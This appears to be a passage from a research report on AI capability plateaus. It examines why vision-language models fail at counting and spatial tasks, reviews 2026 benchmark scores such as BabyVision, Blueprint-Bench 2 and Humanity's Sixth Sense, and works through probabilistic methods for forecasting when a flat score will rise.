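Other researchers place the problem inside the model. The main explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Explanation | What should end the plateau | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| The training data omit the skill | collecting examples of it | more captions of the usual kind |
| The image encoder loses detail | a new encoder, or tools that crop and zoom | training or enlarging the language part |
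| The language part doesn't use what the encoder supplies | light training of the language part | a new encoder |
| The model mixes up separate objects | handling objects one at a time | more practice at answering immediately |

If missing data cause a plateau, it could end soon after someone collects the data, since developers can add them to their next model's training without changing its design. A new encoder takes longer to develop, but cropping and zooming can help an existing model.

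### Does the encoder lose the detail?

A vision-language model processes images with an image encoder. Many models use a CLIP encoder or a similar one, so they could have the same insensitivity to where things are in an image.

Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* by replacing the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 while keeping the training data the same. With AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict the pieces of an image as well as its caption, accuracy on the counting test CountBenchQA rose from 46.8% to 73.9%. Enlarging LLaVA-1.5 from 7 to 13 billion parameters had added less than two points on the similar test above.

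But accuracy on TallyQA, another counting test, rose only from 70.7% to 71.0%, and the new encoder did worse than the old one on four of the five other tests. Alam and colleagues also suspect that the captions used to train AIMv2 helped it with counting. If so, part of the improvement came from better data, and the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

There is less evidence on cropping and zooming. Zhao and colleagues found that more image detail helped the Qwen models with large photographs, which suggests that zooming in could help. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models recognised content hidden in optical illusions only after the researchers shrank the pictures, because at full resolution the models attended to background detail. The encoder had kept the content of these pictures, and a simple tool can supply the different view that the model needed.

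### Information that the model doesn't use

Researchers test whether a model has the information it needs by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) used pictures of two overlaid patterns of coloured dots, with questions such as which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 47% and 52% overall, roughly chance, while three leading models from early 2026 or before scored 77% to 83%.

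Probes on the encoders identified the direction 83% to 85% of the time. Probes on the last layer of the language part did about as well, so the information was still there when the model chose its answer. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, also argue that models fail to use information their encoders supply. On six visual tasks, they found that probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder alone, even though the models often answered at chance.

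Enlarging the language part of Qwen2.5-VL improved its accuracy on the dot patterns only a little. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 54.7% and the 7-billion version 51.1%, though the larger one ran in a compressed form that may have lowered its score. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples helped much more, raising the small open models to about the level of the leading models. Gazak and colleagues got the whole gain by training only the earlier layers of the language part, and almost none of it by training only the last few.

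The BedBench experiments on coloured blocks gave a similar result. From the image data entering the language part of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a probe recovered the exact number of blocks of every colour for 65.0% of objects. The model itself scored 3.0%, but the comparison is not fair because the probe had been trained on 800 examples of the task and the model on none. After brief training on the same examples, with the image encoder unchanged, the model did about as well as the probe.

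The encoder supplied what the task required, and the language part could learn to use it, but ordinary training had apparently rarely required it to. This makes "unused information" hard to separate from "missing data". The result is evidence against the encoder explanation for this task, since no new encoder was needed.

### Seeing each object and knowing the total

A probe's success at counting does not necessarily show that the model represents the total. Pang and colleagues trained their probe to decide whether each position on a Go board held a black stone, then added up the results outside the model. The probe's success with up to 120 stones shows only that the model encoded every stone.

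A comparison task gives better evidence. The small model could not count the stones in pictures of 50 to 99, but it could judge whether a list of letters had as many items as there were stones more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It must therefore have had some sense of the total. Its wrong answers when counting also clustered on a few values, such as 49, the largest number it had learned to match with a picture. Similarly, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered close to chance above eight stones on small boards, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

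Pang and colleagues conclude that more data will not be enough, and that models need a shared representation of number for pictures and text. Their Go-board experiment doesn't establish this, because they withheld pictures with more than 49 stones. The model did not extend its counting beyond the examples it was given, but it might have succeeded with a wider range of them.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) avoided the adding problem by reading the count from a single position at the end of the question. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on pictures of one to nine objects, and most types of probe recovered the right count well. Pushing the activations towards the right count also improved the answers, though the researchers had to know that count to choose the direction. A more practical method used a probe to predict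 when an answer would be wrong and then prompted the model to try again, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points without retraining.

### Keeping objects apart

A model can detect every feature in a picture and still combine them wrongly, for example by reporting a red square when the picture shows a green square and a red circle. Keeping each object's features together is what psychologists call the binding problem. People make these mistakes when they have to answer quickly, and avoid them by looking at one object at a time.

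In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. When searching for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were about 90% accurate with five objects, but accuracy fell sharply as the number grew. They counted accurately up to about five objects and then got worse, but less so when every object had its own colour and shape. An encoder that blurred crowded pictures would presumably have impaired both searches, so these results favour a binding problem over lost detail as the explanation.

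If binding is the problem, going through the objects one by one should solve it. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count objects in pictures containing up to 10. One version gave the number immediately, while the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. On pictures of 11 to 15 objects, the first version's accuracy fell to 0%, but the second still did well.

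Part of this difference may have a simpler cause. The first version had never practised giving an answer above 10, whereas the second numbered its objects as it listed them and could read the total off its own text. In effect, pointing turned a visual count into a text count, which Pang and colleagues had found much easier for models. The visual search result is stronger evidence for binding, because each answer is just true or false. Both versions learned to find a single target among 50 objects, but only the one that pointed still succeeded with several targets, which should have made the task easier.

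Pointing did not solve counting on real photographs, where both versions did poorly even with numbers of objects they had been trained on. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted dots perfectly, so the difficulty with crowded pictures is not permanent.

### How far the repairs carry over

Most of these fixes took a few thousand examples or fewer, but they were often narrow. When Gazak and colleagues trained models only on dot patterns drawn on a square grid, the models did no better on patterns drawn on a circular one. But training on the full mixture carried over a little, adding 4.4 points on the perception benchmark BLINK.

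Rotation was harder than other movements. Training on rotation questions alone left accuracy at chance. The encoder probes also did worst on rotation, at 57% to 78%, compared with 97% to 100% for shifts and changes of size. The encoder explanation may therefore be right for rotation, though it is wrong for the other movements.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang found a similar limit when they fine-tuned CLIP on 300,000 examples, including many spatial captions. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.6 points on two tests with similar pictures, but fell by 4.3 points on their own photographs, which show objects in unusual places.

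A model that has learned to count may still not use its counts to answer related questions. After the BedBench training, Qwen3.5 could usually report the number of blocks of each colour. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. A forecaster who expects new data to end a plateau should therefore check whether the data cover the exact task being forecast or only a related one.

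## Visual and spatial scores across successive leading models

The training repairs described so far were mostly narrow, but commercial developers can combine many of them in one model. Comparing successive leading models on the same test shows how much such combined changes have improved performance. On several visual tests, the best scores rose from far below human level to about human level in less than a year. But on a new test from October 2026, the best model still got almost half the questions wrong.

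### Baselines from 2024

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues at Apple, 2024) introduced SPACE, a set of 15 tests adapted from psychology. In five of them, a model watches a video of a walk through an environment, then has to estimate directions and distances, pick the right map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The psychologist Edward Tolman used shortcuts in the 1940s to study whether rats form mental maps. The other ten tests are mostly pencil-and-paper exercises, such as recognising a rotated shape.

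Leading models scored near chance on several tests of both kinds, including mental rotation, mazes and imagining the view from another position. On the main navigation tests, they stayed near chance even when the researchers replaced the first-person view with a simple map, so the first-person perspective was not the only difficulty. The strongest models did much better on some tests of attention and memory, especially when the researchers turned the pictures into grids of text characters.

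In the same year, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and others reported in "Vision language models are blind" that leading models often failed at questions such as whether two lines cross or two circles overlap.

### BabyVision

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 388 questions that require almost no language or specialist knowledge. Its 22 question types include following a line through a tangle, solving a maze, finding the one shape that differs and counting stacked blocks. The researchers chose the types by consulting children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development.

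Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the test. When it appeared in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children. According to the technology news site The Decoder, three-year-olds got about 40% right, Gemini 3 Pro 45%, six-year-olds 65% and twelve-year-olds 88%. Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds is only one question, and all the children came from one school, but these limitations don't matter much for the comparison with older children because the gap is so large.

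Size made little difference within Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family. The versions that reason before answering scored 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. That is a gain of 7.6 points from a 59-fold increase in parameters. If each tenfold increase in size kept adding the same number of points, reaching 90% would take about 16 more such increases. On an S-shaped curve through the smallest and largest models, it would take about 12, which would still require a model too large for anyone to build.

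Chen and colleagues suspected that models lose detail when they translate pictures into words. People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture, so the researchers also asked image generators to draw the answers to 280 adapted questions. The generators of the time still did poorly, and the best one got 18.3% right and solved none of the mazes.

Six months later, the leading models scored about 90%. A table that ProPakistani published in July 2026 lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.7% for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues had suggested that progress might require new designs or training methods as well as more parameters. Scores rose so quickly that additional parameters alone are very unlikely to explain the improvement.

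The two sets of scores are not quite comparable, because the July models could run Python code. The January tests used the models' default settings, which normally don't include this. A short program can do some of the visual work, such as comparing two shapes pixel by pixel or solving a maze once it has separated the walls from the paths. On three other visual tests in the same table, Python added between 1.6 and 10.4 points. If it adds about as much on BabyVision, most of the 41-point rise had other causes. But programs are unusually well suited to mazes and hidden differences, so Python could add more there.

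If the 22 types of question were equally common, a model could also fail two of them completely and still score 91%. Counting stacked blocks would likely be one of them, since the best model score in January was 20.5%, compared with 100% for people, and the models in the BedBench experiments also did badly on block counts.

### Furniture and floor plans

The research organisation Epoch AI tests whether models can find mistakes in assembled furniture. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a Chinese news brief, the test has 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture. The model must compare each photograph with the assembly instructions and identify the error.

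gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead. With 60 photographs, each score has a standard error of five or six points, so chance can't explain the 52-point rise. Astra typically took about three minutes to answer, which is too slow to guide someone during assembly. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind the best models.

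Floor plans show a similar rise. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment, from which it has to draw the floor plan. The model does this for 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes on what it has learned. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to each other:

connection score = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

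If the true plan has six connections and the model draws six, five of them correct, the connection score is 5/7, or 0.71. The other half of the score covers features such as the number of rooms and how many doors each has. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

GPT-5.5 led with 0.362 when the test came out in May 2026. By the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score. The task is still far from solved, because both scores are well below 1. The human score is uncertain, since people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across apartments, their average would have a standard error of about 0.06, so Gemini could be somewhat better or worse than people.

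Progress was uneven for individual developers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, down from 0.245 for Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.336, slightly below GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.497. Someone comparing only two consecutive releases from either company in mid-2026 could easily have reported a plateau.

### Where people are still far ahead

*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a 522-question test that the AI company Elorian built with Scale AI, a supplier of training data and benchmarks. The questions concern things that a photograph or video implies but doesn't show directly. One picture shows a striped flag flying against an open sky, and the question is which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered right to left on all three attempts.

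In October 2026, people scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 53.6%. Astra trailed people by 34 to 43 points in each of the test's four areas: events over time, physical space, social understanding and context. An answer gets credit only if it meets every point on a written list. People still pass nearly all the time, which suggests that the requirements are reasonable.

Older models did much worse on the same test, so the low score does not show a plateau. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 30.0%, almost 24 points less than Astra, which came out two months later. Among Google's smaller and faster Flash models, Gemini 3.5 scored 32.6%, followed by 31.9% for 3.6, 39.8% for 3.7 and 41.6% for 3.8. If scores keep rising like this, models could match people fairly soon, but a trend over a few months is a weak basis for predicting when.

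People were also far ahead on a second furniture test. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used videos of real assembly instead of photographs. Its multiple-choice questions cover which parts touch, which connection was made first and which piece is which as the video goes on. People answered more than 94% of the questions correctly, and the best of about two dozen models answered around 41% correctly, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The study came out before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether Astra's success with photographs carries over to video.

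### Why these scores can't isolate scale

Developers change the data, the reasoning training and the tools along with model size, so a rise in the score can't be attributed to size alone. But some comparisons limit how much of the rise size can explain.

In Anthropic's 5.5 generation, floor-plan scores rise with model size, from 0.330 for Haiku to 0.393 for Sonnet and 0.512 for Opus. But Haiku 5.5 also outscored Opus 4.7, an earlier model from the company's larger line, which scored 0.245. Unless Haiku has grown enormously, something other than size must explain that difference.

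OpenAI's models show the same pattern on Humanity's Sixth Sense. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and the more expensive GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol, the next version of the cheaper model, scored 46.6%, closing about two thirds of the gap. Astra's larger size may have helped it improve first, but the cheaper line later achieved most of the same gain.

The effect of reasoning is easier to measure, because some developers release the same model with and without it. On BabyVision, reasoning raised the largest Qwen3-VL's score only from 19.5% to 22.2%, although newer models may have learned to use it better for visual problems.

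Tools also make visual scores harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes 161 tasks on scientific images, for which models can run code and crop, enlarge or mark the image. One task was to find a protein spot in a laboratory image and read its molecular weight range from a scale. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times and drew reference lines, but it read the position of the spot's printed label instead of the spot.

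Using tools more did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, though Sonnet used tools 3.6 times as often. The best result, 64% for Gemini 4 Carbon, also depends on a strict scoring rule that requires a model to be right on all three attempts at a task. GPT-6 Astra solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once but only 63% on all three attempts.

A score like this depends on the model, its tools and the rules of the test, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 setups also showed. The Qwen3-VL results on BabyVision come closer to isolating scale than any comparison between generations, and they show only a weak effect of size.

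### New tests start from current failures

Researchers have little reason to publish a test that every model passes. They look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, and sometimes test candidate questions on current models before including them, as Kazemi and colleagues did for BIG-Bench Extra Hard. New tests with low scores will keep appearing as long as models fail at anything.

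Suppose there are 1,000 simple visual tasks, and the best models fail 400 of them in the first year, 200 in the second and 100 in the third. Each year, a researcher picks 50 of the tasks that models still fail and publishes them as a new test. The best score on each new test is zero, even though by the third year models can do 300 of the 400 tasks they failed in the first. From these scores, a reader can tell that models still fail some tasks, but not whether they fail fewer than before.

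Some tests involve less selection. Chen and colleagues based BabyVision's question types on what children can do, so models' low scores in January were better evidence of a broad weakness than low scores on a collection of known failures would have been. Announcements can add further selection. All six examples in Elorian's announcement are questions that three leading models got wrong on every attempt. Those models answered between 42% and 54% of the whole test correctly, so a reader who saw only the examples would underestimate them.

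Following old tests has the opposite bias, because once a test is public, developers can collect similar examples and train on them, even if they never use the actual questions. Chen and colleagues assembled 1,400 training examples in the same way as their test, which suggests that a company with more money could easily do the same. Scores on an old test may then rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure, as they did in the training experiments with dot patterns and coloured blocks.

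### A general ability or separate repairs

The rise in scores could mean that models are getting better at visual and spatial problems in general, or that developers are fixing one tested task after another. If the improvement is general, a task that models still fail may be solved without anyone working on it. If it comes from separate fixes, someone has to notice the failure and collect data for it.

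Three models took BabyVision, Blueprint-Bench 2 and Humanity's Sixth Sense:

| | BabyVision, with Python | Blueprint-Bench 2 | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 0.386 | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 0.336 | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 0.295 | 25.5% |
| People | 94.1% (no Python) | 0.586 | 93.1% |

The table contains evidence for both readings. Claude Fable 5 was within four points of adults on BabyVision but almost 60 points behind people on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Social questions don't explain the difference, because the model scored 37.1% on the questions about physical space alone, compared with 94.9% for people. Lucky guesses on BabyVision can't explain it either, since about two thirds of its questions aren't multiple choice. Python may explain some of it, because code is less useful for judging the wind from a flag than for solving a maze. Anyone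 who took the BabyVision score as a sign of human-level vision would have badly overestimated the model's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

On the other hand, the three models come in the same order on all three tests. Three models could match this way by chance, but the pattern holds in a larger group. Eleven models appear both on Andon Labs' leaderboard and among the higher scores in Elorian's table, and their two rankings have a correlation of about 0.9. Drawing a floor plan and judging the wind have little in common, so separate fixes for each would be unlikely to produce such close agreement. The shared factor may not be spatial, however, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, including following instructions and checking their own work.

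The strongest evidence for general improvement is the gain between two models released before Humanity's Sixth Sense was published in October 2026. OpenAI could not have trained either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra on the published questions, yet Astra scored almost 24 points higher than Sol. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar scenes, but the questions are so varied that fixes to a few specific weaknesses are unlikely to account for the gain.

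General improvement therefore seems to account for a good part of the rise, but it has raised some abilities much more than others. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the furniture videos would help show how far this improvement extends, because the objects would be familiar but the task new. Repeating the concept-hacking experiments with BabyVision's pictures would test whether models have learned only what such puzzles usually look like.

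## How forecasters can use a plateau

A forecaster who finds a new plateau can assume it will continue, assume it will end, or look for its cause before predicting anything. Each approach would have given correct forecasts for some earlier plateaus and wrong ones for others. The best choice depends partly on how far ahead the forecaster is predicting, and partly on whether the forecast is for larger models or for a particular date.

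### Three policies

Forecasters can reasonably extend the flat line. If a score hasn't moved over a 34-fold increase in parameters, as with Qwen3.5's block counts, the natural prediction for a model twice as large is the same score. This requires no theory of the task, and it will usually be right about the next few months because most plateaus last longer than that. Wei and colleagues also give reasons why scale might never produce some abilities. Hardware may limit scaling first, the task may be too unlike the training data, or the ability may appear and then level off below the standard that users need.

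The same researchers gave the best-known statement of the opposite policy, which is to presume that a plateau will break, when they called the tasks that models can't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". The main argument for this policy is the past record, since PaLM ended the plateau on 48% of the flat BIG-Bench tasks in one generation. The policy also doesn't require knowing how a plateau will end. Larger models ended some plateaus and better instructions or reasoning training ended others, and a forecaster who predicted a break would have been right in all these cases.

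A forecaster can first diagnose what keeps the score flat, then forecast whether that will change. For example, Kamath and colleagues traced failures on spatial relations to what captions leave out. Lourie and colleagues urge similar caution about scaling laws in general, recommending that researchers check that a trend holds in their own experiments before relying on it. Diagnosis takes time and access to the model, and it can be wrong.

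### The record of past forecasts

Several researchers have made forecasts about specific failures that later results can test:

| Forecast | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's developers: Word in Context may need a different model design | 2020 | PaLM beat chance with the same general design |
| Wei and colleagues: flat tasks are good candidates for emergence | 2022 | models beat chance on seven of the eight tasks with follow-up results |
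| Leo Gao: models will keep struggling to combine facts silently | 2023 | wrong by 2026 on Gao's own test question |
| A team measuring work without written reasoning: models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 (median) | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra probably passed it in September 2026 |
| ARC Prize: models will need more moves than people in ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median player on 96% of levels |

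In most of these errors, progress came sooner, or by a simpler route, than the forecasters expected. But the record is biased in favour of optimists. A prediction that models will still fail at something in 2026 is easy to refute, whereas calling a task a candidate for emergence sets no date, so no result can show that it was wrong.

Some optimistic forecasts would also have been wrong. GPT-4 did badly on Memo Trap, the task of changing the end of a famous phrase, although PaLM's partial recovery on it might have led forecasters to expect the next leading model to do well.

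Forecasts from training loss can also be too optimistic. GPT-4.5 had a better loss after pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) than the reasoning model o3, but scored lower on Anthropic's internal capability index (137 against 149), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The article also reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much.

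The most carefully scored forecasts come from very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting values. Each suddenly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Before that, part of the network learned to attend to the previous token, and Howe used this precursor to forecast when the ability would appear. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tested it on two new set-ups. The predicted ranges contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other.

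Howe also designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and trained ten networks that could not learn to copy sequences. The precursor appeared in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. It gave none when it also required early signs of copying in the output. These results support diagnosis but show that a partial diagnosis can mislead. The forecasts are about single training runs, so they don't show whether the method could predict what a larger model will learn.

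### How predictable task scores are

Researchers can predict a model's overall loss much better than they can predict any particular skill. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to how seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. One task is a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss falls smoothly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, but the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. A forecaster who had results only from the smaller models would have had little reason to expect this improvement.

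Lourie and colleagues found a predictable trend in 18 of 46 tasks. In the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The count of 18 probably understates how many tasks are predictable, because a trend qualified only if a simple transformation made it linear. A more flexible formula might fit some of the others.

The shape of the curve also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in one research group's data and followed a clean trend in another's. The two experiments differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one dataset only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster should therefore check how wide a range of models a reported plateau covers before asking what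 causes it.

Predicting a new model's scores is easier once someone has run a few tests on it. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) looked for small sets of BIG-Bench tasks that would let them predict performance on the whole collection. They found a set that was as informative about new model families as BIG-Bench Hard and a third of its size. This reduces the testing needed, but a forecaster can't use it on a model that nobody has trained yet.

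#### Formulas with bends

The scaling law with a floor can't produce a flat start followed by a rise. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. It joins several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend and a flat start, it becomes

error = e + b × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

Here C is a measure of scale, such as training compute, and e is the error floor. When C is far below d, the large bracket is close to 1 and the error stays near e + b, the level expected from guessing. When C is far above d, the part of the error above e falls in proportion to C^(−c). The constant f sets how sharp the bend is.

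Suppose a test has four options and no floor, so that e = 0 and b = 0.75, and take c = 1 and f = 0.2. Accuracy then changes as follows:

| Compute, as a multiple of d | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25.0% |
| 1/2 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 62.7% |
| 4 | 81.3% |

At half the compute needed to reach the bend, the model is only half a percentage point above chance. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so that gain is too small to detect. The same measurements would fit a bend at twice the compute, a bend at a thousand times the compute, or no bend at all.

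The formula has predicted well once a bend is visible. When Caballero and colleagues compared five formulas on held-out results at larger scale, theirs was the most accurate on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In most of these comparisons, however, the fitting data already included the region around a bend.

In their experiment with four-digit addition, accuracy bent upwards at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate accurately only when they included some runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times as many. They also averaged more than 1,000 training runs for each point on the curve, which would be far too expensive with a large model. The formula can therefore describe past bends and the rise that follows them, but it can't reliably predict the next one.

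#### Earlier warnings and unlucky runs

Light training on the task itself can give an earlier warning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning makes an ability emerge in weaker models. By measuring this shift, the researchers could predict the point of emergence for ordinary models, using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. If developers quadrupled compute every year, this would give up to a year's notice. The researchers warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

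Chance may also make a curve look flat. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports evidence that models of the same size either solve certain tasks reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting values. Larger models succeed more often. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 30% for a medium one and 40% for a large one. There is a 34% chance that all three fail (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), and their scores will then look flat even though the chance of success has doubled. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so outsiders can't easily check whether chance explains a plateau.

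These uncertainties are a reason to forecast with probabilities instead of extending a single trend line. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for extrapolating scaling laws give only a single best estimate. A forecaster can't use such an estimate to judge how likely the trend is to break.

### Forecasts by compute and forecasts by date

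"Will a model solve this by the end of 2028?" is a broader question than "Will a model trained with ten times as much compute solve this?" because it also allows for better algorithms, data, tools and post-training.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. That is less than 40 times the compute used to train the largest PaLM model of 2022. A plot of scores against compute therefore shows those four years of progress within a fairly short stretch of the compute axis.

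Loss does not capture all of this progress either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan, in response, agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later.

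In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this extra gain from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the loss of the model it was built on. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. The sample is small and contains no closed models, but the result suggests that a forecast based on loss alone would miss roughly half of the yearly gain.

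A simple way to separate the two kinds of forecast is to write

score at date t = F(C × G, t)

where C is the compute used for training and G is how much further better algorithms make each operation go. Their product is often called effective compute. F is the scaling curve, which can itself change with t as developers add data, tools or new training methods.

Suppose the curve bends upwards at 100 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms don't improve, models reach the bend in 3.3 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold and models reach the bend in 1.9 years. But if the curve has no bend, neither more hardware nor more efficient algorithms will raise the score, and it will rise only if F changes. Developers changed F when they reinforced skills such as colour counting with a few hundred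 relevant examples.

In practice, C and G are not independent. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale and more at large scale. Experiments on small models can therefore make a new method look less useful than it would be in a leading model.

### A worked forecast

Suppose someone wants the probability that a particular flat task will stop being flat within a year. A simple starting point is the share s of similar plateaus that ended over T years. If the chance was the same every year, it was

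yearly chance = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/T)

Suppose that within four years models had solved 36 of the 45 tasks that were flat in 2022. Then 20% of the plateaus would remain, and the yearly chance of a plateau ending would be 1 − 0.2^(1/4), or about 33%.

Now suppose that the forecaster finds evidence that is three times as likely if a break is near as if it isn't. For example, light training might repair 60% of the tasks that models go on to solve within a year but only 20% of the others. These percentages are invented too. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three:

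- odds before the evidence: 0.33/0.67, or about 0.5
- odds after the evidence: 3 × 0.5, or about 1.5
- probability after the evidence: 1.5/2.5, or about 60%

If the forecaster instead found evidence three times as likely when no break is near, the probability would fall to about 14%.

The figure of 36 is an assumption, and nobody has documented a count for the whole list. Since only eight tasks have follow-up results, the answer depends heavily on what happened to the other 37:

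| Assumption | Share of plateaus that ended | Yearly chance | After favourable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the other 37 ended | 7 of 45 in four years | 4% | 11% |
| Half of the other 37 ended | 57% in four years | 19% | 41% |
| PaLM's record, counted as two years | 42 of 87 | 28% | 54% |
| Illustration | 36 of 45 in four years | 33% | 60% |
| The eight tasks are typical | 7 of 8 in four years | 41% | 67% |

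It is hard to believe that none of the other plateaus ended, given how much models have improved. The eight also may not be typical, because researchers did not choose them at random. PaLM's record avoids this selection problem, but the length of the period is uncertain. It is roughly two years if measured from GPT-3, but shorter if measured from LaMDA, which also failed these tasks. Around 30% a year seems a reasonable starting estimate, with a wide margin of error.

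This estimate is for models beating chance. A forecast that models will match people should start lower, because performance on many tasks stays between chance and human level for some time.

Whether to extend the flat line or presume a break depends on the length of the forecast. At a 33% chance of a break each year, the chance of no break is 90% over three months, 67% over one year and 45% over two. Extending the flat line is therefore the better bet until somewhere between one and two years ahead, when a break becomes more likely than not.

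Assuming that a plateau has the same chance of ending every year is also too simple, because easy plateaus end first. Suppose half of all plateaus have a 60% chance of ending in any year and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first year, 35% of them end. After three years, most of the remaining plateaus are hard ones, and the chance that a remaining plateau ends in the fourth year is only 14%. A forecaster would therefore give a lower estimate for a task that has stayed flat through several generations of models than for one that researchers discovered last month.

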